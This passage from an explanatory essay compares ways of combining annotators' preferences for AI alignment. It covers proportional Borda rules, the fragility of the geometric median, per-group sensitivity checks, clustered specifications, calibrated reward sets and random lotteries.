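The rules' ranking is less stable when annotators have unequal weights. With one random set of weights per dataset, the mean scored 2.4 on the two-feature Moral Machine data, ahead of the angular mean at 1.5 and the geometric median at 0.3. The geometric median again beat the angular mean on the kidney data, by 4.1 to 3.4. According to the accompanying text, both the mean and the geometric median fail on these two datasets, but in the table each fails on only one. The angular mean passed on every dataset,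 including two smaller kidney studies. It also stayed proportional in tests on two-feature data with unevenly spread options, although those tests used the same low threshold.

### Ranking each batch separately

Borda and Proportional Sequential Borda keep all the annotators' vectors and use them to rank each new batch, rather than producing a value specification. Borda ranks the options by their Borda scores. Here, an option gets one point each time an annotator ranks another option below it.

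*Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduces Proportional Sequential Borda, a rule designed to give minorities a share of every ranking. Each group starts with a budget equal to its population share times the number of pairs of options. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the remaining option with the most Borda points, with each group's points weighted by its remaining budget. Each choice uses up one unit of budget for every option still below it. These units come out of the groups' budgets in proportion to the points each group gave the chosen option, as far as the budgets allow.

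Suppose 70% of annotators rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other 30% rank them in reverse. Four answers form six pairs, so the two groups' budgets are 4.2 and 1.8.

| Place | Majority's budget | Minority's budget | Answer chosen | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 | A | Majority pays 3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | D | Minority pays 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | B | Majority pays 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | C | None |

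Ordinary Borda copies the majority's ranking and gives the minority none of the six pairs. The sequential version gives it two, D above B and D above C. Lederer proves that each group of people with the same ranking gets at least its proportional share of the pairs, rounded down, in every batch.

No fixed vector can match this. If two groups have opposite vectors and the options in a batch lie almost on a straight line, a fixed vector will usually rank them exactly as one group does and agree with the other on nothing. Baharav and colleagues show that such cases matter less as batches grow, because each group's agreement within a batch gets closer to its long-run average. With ten options and two features, requiring proportionality within each batch lowered the angular mean's score from 1.9 to 1.0 on the Moral Machine data and from 2.8 to 2.6 on food rescue.

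The stronger guarantee helps less when a system gives only one answer. First place always goes to the ordinary Borda winner, so the minority gets its share lower down the ranking, where users may never see it. With two options, the 30% group is due 0.3 of a pair, which rounds down to zero, so the majority wins every time. Under the angular mean, the same group wins 30% of such disputes in the long run.

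Separate rankings can also be inconsistent. In the example, D ranks above B when all four answers are available, but B ranks above D when they are the only two. Developers would also have to keep all the vectors and consult them for every decision, which averaging was partly meant to avoid.

### Whether proportionality is the right standard

Some decisions should go to the majority. Lederer accepts that copying a 51% group's ranking over a 49% group's is desirable in some elections. In AI systems, a proportional rule can also give a minority too much say. If 5% of annotators want a system to insult some of its users, individual proportionality still applies to them. Developers who think certain conduct is unacceptable need a separate constraint to rule it out, however they combine the vectors.

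Counting pairs also treats every pair as equally important. In the 120-degree example, the minority wins a disputed pair under the mean when its score gap is more than 2.33 times the majority's. The angular mean lowers this threshold to 1.69, which is equivalent to raising the minority's weight in the mean from 30% to 37%. At 150 degrees, the equivalent weight is 42%. Members of the majority could object that their votes count for less the more the other group disagrees with them. Baharav and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers defend the mean for systems that use the size of the scores, not just the order of the options.

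A result can pass a proportionality test and still be unreasonable. Lederer gives an example with six equally common rankings of five options, where the result only has to agree with each ranking on at least one of the ten pairs of options. A result that puts option A first and option B second passes because every ranking places A above B, even though all six rank B last. A proportional rule therefore also needs to meet other requirements, such as unanimity.

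The main reply is that a value specification with a fixed vector settles every comparison with the same weights, so a group that loses one dispute will lose similar ones for as long as the system uses that vector. In elections, a group that loses one vote may win the next, on another question or in another coalition. Baharav and colleagues say they measure agreement over many decisions because these losses accumulate. This is a good reason to give minorities some influence, though it doesn't show that their share of the pairs should exactly match their share of the population.

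The basic requirement protects only people with identical preferences. If 30 out of 100 annotators have similar but slightly different vectors, each is due 1% of pairs, and the group is guaranteed nothing more. Lederer defines a stronger requirement for rankings. For any group with a share α of the population, the result must agree with at least one member on at least that share of the pairs, though the member can differ from pair to pair. Proportional Sequential Borda fails this requirement, but the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, a variant with a more elaborate payment scheme, satisfies it. Lederer also proves that under both rules, the members of any such group agree with the result on at least about α/4 of the pairs on average.

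Developers who use a geometric median can check how much say each group gets by clustering the annotators' vectors, or choosing groups they have reason to worry about, and sampling pairs that the system will face. For each group, they count the pairs on which most members disagree with most other annotators, and the share of these on which the specification matches the group's majority. With 1,000 such pairs, the sampling error is about three percentage points. If the specification matches the majority of a group with 30% of the annotators on almost none of them, the high agreement on all pairs comes from questions that were never in dispute.

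Such a check takes the options as given. Feffer notes in a summary of the paper that a real car might sound a warning or use an emergency brake, which the Moral Machine didn't offer. Feffer also notes that settling questions by vote leaves no room for people to reconcile their values through discussion. When a group keeps losing, developers can also ask its members what other response they would accept, and add it to the options before combining anyone's weights.

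## Deciding between one point, several points and a lottery

A single vector describes a group well when most annotators' vectors lie around it. When the annotators form separate camps, a single vector has to be either close to one camp or somewhere between them, where no annotator's vector lies. The geometric median tends to be close to one camp, while the mean tends to fall between them.

### One person can move the median the whole way

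Suppose 101 annotators form two camps 10 units apart, one with 51 people and the other with 50, and everyone in a camp has the same vector. The geometric median is the larger camp's vector. If one member of that camp switches to the other, the other camp becomes the larger one and the median moves all 10 units. The mean moves by 10/101, or about 0.1. These results are the same whether each annotator's vector has one weight or 24.

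The median's breakdown point of one half protects it against outliers but doesn't stop it from jumping from one camp to the other, because such a jump stays within the range of the honest reports.

The median's stability depends on how many reports lie near the middle. In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, a paper on deleting people's data from trained models, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) show that adding m records to a list of numbers moves its median by at most about m/2 places. How far the value shifts therefore depends on the gaps between the middle reports. If 101 reports are evenly spaced from 0 to 10 and the person at 0 moves to 10, the median goes from 5 to 5.1, about as far as the mean moves. If the reports instead form two tight camps of 51 and 50, one person switching from the larger camp to the smaller moves the median the whole distance between them. *Non-parametric Differentially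 Private Confidence Intervals for the Median* (2021) adds that changing one entry can move a median across the entire permitted range, but rarely does so in typical data.

Representing preferences as directions instead of vectors doesn't remove the instability. Mio and Needham (2025), in *Robust Representation and Estimation of Barycenters and Modes of Probability Measures*, put two groups at opposite points of a circle. The median sits at the larger group and moves to the opposite point when that group's share falls below one half. At exactly one half, every point on the circle is a median. The angular mean, which minimizes the sum of squared distances, can be just as unstable. When Mio and Needham drew samples of 100 from a distribution with two opposite peaks, the mean jumped between the top and the bottom of the circle, and it still did so with larger samples.

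Annotators within real camps differ from each other more than they do in these camps, which makes the jump smaller. The table shows roughly how far the geometric median moves when one of the 101 annotators changes sides, assuming each of 24 fitted weights has an independent error.

| Standard deviation of the error in each weight | Shift of the geometric median | Shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|
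| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The better the measurements, the more one person matters.

### A procedure for checking a single point

Developers can find out whether they have this problem before they adopt a result:

1. Compute the result with at least three distances and two codings of the features. If the results rank many pairs of answers differently, the choice of metric or units is settling those pairs and needs its own defence.
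2. Remove one group of annotators at a time. If the result jumps, it depends on who happened to take part.
3. Report how far each group is from the result and how often it loses disputed pairs. A distant group that loses nearly all of them has almost no say.
4. Look for clusters, including clusters that cut across the known groups. Two or more well-separated clusters of similar size mean that no single point describes the annotators.

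As an invented example, 40 annotators come from three sources and have one of three (humour, caution) vectors.

| Source | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Paid panel | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Experts | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 12 | 9 |

For the second coding, the developers score caution from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, which divides every caution weight by four. All results below are converted back to the original scale.

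| Distance | Original coding | Caution scored from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| City-block | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Euclidean | (−0.14, 2.05) | (−0.75, 2.30) |
| Largest-coordinate | (−0.5, 2.5) | (−0.88, 2.5) |

All six results rank the less funny of two equally cautious answers higher. The two that differ most in direction are 23 degrees apart, so they rank about 13% of pairs in opposite orders if the options are evenly spread. Many developers could accept that, and if they considered nothing further, they might adopt the geometric median.

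Removing one source at a time gives a different impression.

| Source removed | Geometric median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.14, 2.05) | (0.90, 1.75) |
| Volunteers | (−1, 2) | (0.28, 1.96) |
| Paid panel | (3, 1) | (1.08, 1.68) |
| Experts | (3, 1) | (1.27, 1.63) |

Without the panel or the experts, the geometric median moves from mildly against jokes to strongly in favour of them, and 42% of pairs change. The median also moves to (3, 1) about a third of the time when the developers remove 15 annotators at random, so the change doesn't show that these two sources are special. Comparing the two kinds of removal shows whether a result depends on one group or is fragile whoever leaves.

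A stricter version of this check looks for the smallest number of annotators whose removal changes the result. Here that number is two. Removing any two of the 21 annotators who dislike jokes moves the geometric median to (3, 1).

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ran such a check on public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. They estimated each vote's influence, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, dropping 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. In both votes, the new first-place model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to carefully designed questions, the top model changed only after they dropped 92 of 3,355 votes.

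Huang and colleagues say that such fragility often indicates a weak signal relative to the noise, and they recommend richer feedback and better questions. That advice suits a leaderboard with two nearly equal models, but it doesn't help with two camps that disagree sincerely, since more precise data would only bring the vectors within each camp closer together. Huang and colleagues' search also relies on a linear approximation and can miss fragile cases. With annotator vectors, removing people from each cluster in turn and recomputing the median exactly is safer and takes very little time.

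For the third check, a pair counts as disputed for a source if most of the source's members disagree with most of the other annotators. When the options are evenly spread, half of all pairs are disputed for each source.

| Source | Average distance from the geometric median | Disputed pairs won |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 2.7 | 16% |
| Paid panel | 2.0 | 84% |
| Experts | 1.5 | 84% |

The volunteers lose most disputes, though they are as numerous as the panel. But the real division is between two camps of 21 and 19 annotators, and each source has members in both. The vectors (−1, 2) and (−1, 3) are 1 unit apart, and both are more than 4 units from (3, 1), so the annotators with the first two vectors form one camp and those with the third form the other. A breakdown by source alone would not show the four volunteers who dislike jokes and the two experts who like them.

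Clusters are harder to see with 24 noisy weights, and most clustering software returns clusters even when the data contain none. A reasonable test is to fit each person's vector twice, from separate halves of their answers, and see whether people fall in the same cluster both times. An unusual cluster may reflect either error or real dissent, so it also needs to be checked for which before anyone discards it.

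In this example the mean is much more stable than the geometric median, but it is more than 1.9 units from every annotator, so it doesn't describe any of them well.

### Several specifications with people grouped around them

If the annotators form camps, developers can give each camp its own specification. Two geometric medians, (3, 1) and (−1, 2), would cut the average distance between the 40 annotators and their specification from 2.1 to 0.2.

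Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let the groups form by themselves. Each person has a table of how well each option serves each value, a set of weights on the values, and two bounds on how far they would move, one for the table and one for the weights. The procedure links two people if the distance between their tables and the distance between their weights are each less than the smaller of the pair's corresponding bounds. At each step, everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to and a little back towards their own original preferences, and the procedure then updates the links. Each group that remains linked settles on one agreement.

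Within a group, that agreement maximises total utility. Each gap is divided by one minus the weight that a person puts on the value concerned, and the person's utility falls with the square of the result. For the tables, this gives a weighted mean rather than a median. Someone who puts a weight of 0.6 on safety counts four times as much on the safety entries as someone who puts 0.2 on it.

The bounds are meant to protect people from agreements they would reject, but the linking rule compares people's current positions, not their original ones. Suppose four people start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, and each is willing to move by at most 1.1. Each is linked to the next, and all four can settle at 1.5, which is further than the people who started at 0 and 3 were willing to move.

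Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the two sources that Lera-Leri and colleagues had used. They set the bounds at the quartiles and the maximum of the distances between people, and a smaller bound gave more groups:

| Bound | 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation | 36 countries in the European Values Study |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 groups | 11 groups |
| Median | 8 groups | 2 groups |
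| Third quartile | 3 groups | 1 group |
| Maximum | 1 group | Not run |

With the tightest bound, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many small ones, often of one person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups. One of those groups ranks the policy of becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first of the six, and another ranks it last. Of the two European groups, one contains mostly Eastern countries plus Italy and Portugal and leans towards religiosity, while the other contains mostly Western countries and leans towards permissiveness.

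They report that individual utility improved substantially over the single agreements from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method, and show distributions instead of a single number. In the Dutch data, tighter bounds left more people with high utility. The egalitarian single agreement kept everyone's utility for the tables between −12.33 and −8, where 0 is a perfect match, but most people did better with several agreements. Going from one group to eight also cut the average distance between group members' weights from 0.25 to 0.08.

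Some of this gain comes automatically from dividing people into smaller groups. If every person were a group of one, everyone would have perfect utility without having agreed to anything. The improvement therefore has to be large enough to justify running several specifications, and someone must decide which one applies to each user. People may also learn to understate how far they would move, to end up in a group closer to their own view.

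### A set of reward functions that reproduces the split

Developers who don't know which annotator expressed which preference can't group the annotators, but they can still preserve the disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions, each with a share of the total weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the combined weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

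In the invented example, giving the reward vector (3, 1) a weight of 19/40 and (−1, 2) a weight of 21/40 leaves an error of about 0.002. The best single reward vector, (−1, 3), has an error of 0.12 because it implies a unanimous preference on pairs where the annotators are split almost evenly.

Using every annotator's own reward would be perfectly calibrated but impractical, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect set is computationally hard even for one prompt. If developers could instead draw k annotators at random and use their rewards, the expected squared gap on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, that limit is 0.01, or a typical gap of at most ten percentage points, however many annotators there are. This proves that small, approximately calibrated sets exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them from anonymous votes.

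In practice, they fit one reward to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, readjust all the weights, and repeat. They trained eight rewards this way on each of four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On new prompts, combining two to four rewards gave a smaller error than is possible with any single reward that always picks one winner. The gains tapered off at around six rewards.

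A single reward is a fairly low bar for comparison. If it is used only to pick the preferred answer, it can only predict 100% or 0% on a pair where annotators split 70 to 30. A Bradley–Terry reward could predict 70% if developers read its score gap as a probability, but it would still train only one policy. One of the four datasets, PersonalLLM, also used model scores instead of human annotators. Better evidence for the method is that the rewards in each set ranked 100 answers to the same prompt noticeably differently, so they were not copies of one another.

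Calibrated sets can contain extreme rewards. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the most extreme ones without losing much calibration, but the guarantee is weak when disagreement is common. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, an average of 74% of annotators side with the majority, so every reward must disagree with at least about 26% of judgements. If the threshold for outliers is three times that level, a reward counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with at least 78% of judgements, and the theorem only limits such rewards to half the total weight.

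Matching the annotators' split on every pair of answers also doesn't determine which answer they like most. If half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts B first. If half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly but half put B first, so no number of pairwise comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two populations.

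A system with a set of rewards still needs a way to act on them. It can show several answers, merge them into one, choose the reward that fits the user, or draw a reward at random for each request. Showing several answers works for advice and brainstorming, but not for a self-driving car, which has to choose a single action.

A small portfolio of policies may fit better when the uncertainty is about the aggregation rule and not about the annotators. Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe such a portfolio in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. It contains a nearly optimal policy for each of a wide range of rules, and decision-makers can compare what the policies do before they commit to an exponent.

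### Drawing one annotator at random

The simplest lottery draws one annotator at random and uses that person's vector. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* points out that this random dictatorship is strategyproof and proportional. Annotators can only hurt themselves by misreporting their preferences, because their report matters only when the lottery picks them. A group with 30% of the annotators gets the outcome it prefers on an average of 30% of disputed pairs, whatever the angle between its vector and the majority's.

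The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who studied such rules in the 1970s, nevertheless found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone except the person drawn. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle major social decisions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, whatever the chances of drawing each person, the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare for some sets of preferences. The earlier example of ten labellers with a shared second choice is a milder case of this inefficiency.

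The effects of a lottery depend on how often the developers draw. If they draw once, the 21 cautious annotators in the example have a 52.5% chance of deciding the system's behaviour for as long as it runs, and the other 19 get nothing if they lose. If they draw again for each request, each camp gets its way in proportion to its size over time, but two people with the same question may get opposite treatment, and anyone can try again. Where the camps disagree about whether to answer, a user who wants the answer has a 47.5% chance on each attempt and a 96% chance of getting it within five. Even if only 5% of annotators would allow it, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it. A fixed draw for each user prevents this unless people open new accounts, but it still leaves each person's treatment to luck.

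A lottery can also draw an answer instead of a person. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes one that respects majority rule, so it doesn't give a minority a share proportional to its size.

### Which decisions need one rule

A decision needs a single rule if it affects people who did not choose that rule. Pedestrians can't opt out of the preferences of the passenger in an approaching car, and limits on help with weapons protect nobody if users can choose their own limits. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds the cases where the system can't tell which type of user it is serving and where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A lottery for each request is usually the worst choice here, because it gives up consistency where people most need it. If the annotators are split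 into camps, developers can still use one vector, but they should choose it openly as a ruling between the camps. The angular mean or a per-decision voting rule may give the losing side more influence.

When a choice affects only the user, the AI can behave differently for different users, and forcing one answer on everyone can produce a result that hardly anyone wants. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pooled comparisons without a separate reward model, favours medium summaries, which win 50.3% of comparisons against long summaries and the same share against short ones. Asking users what length they want avoids the problem. If the system has to infer the preference,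 separate reward models require extra training and storage, and Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can create echo chambers. They also advise against reproducing the population's mix of views on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer is often safer.

Many specifications contain both kinds of feature, and developers can handle them separately. In the invented example, the camps disagree about whether jokes are good or bad, but everyone puts a positive weight on caution. If each user sets the weight on humour, developers only need to combine the weights on caution. For a single feature they can use the ordinary median, which has majority support and resists strategic reports. The median weight on caution is 2, and it falls to 1 if the panel or the experts leave, a much smaller change than a reversal on humour. Developers would need to limit the humour setting,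 because otherwise a user could raise it enough to outweigh any amount of caution.
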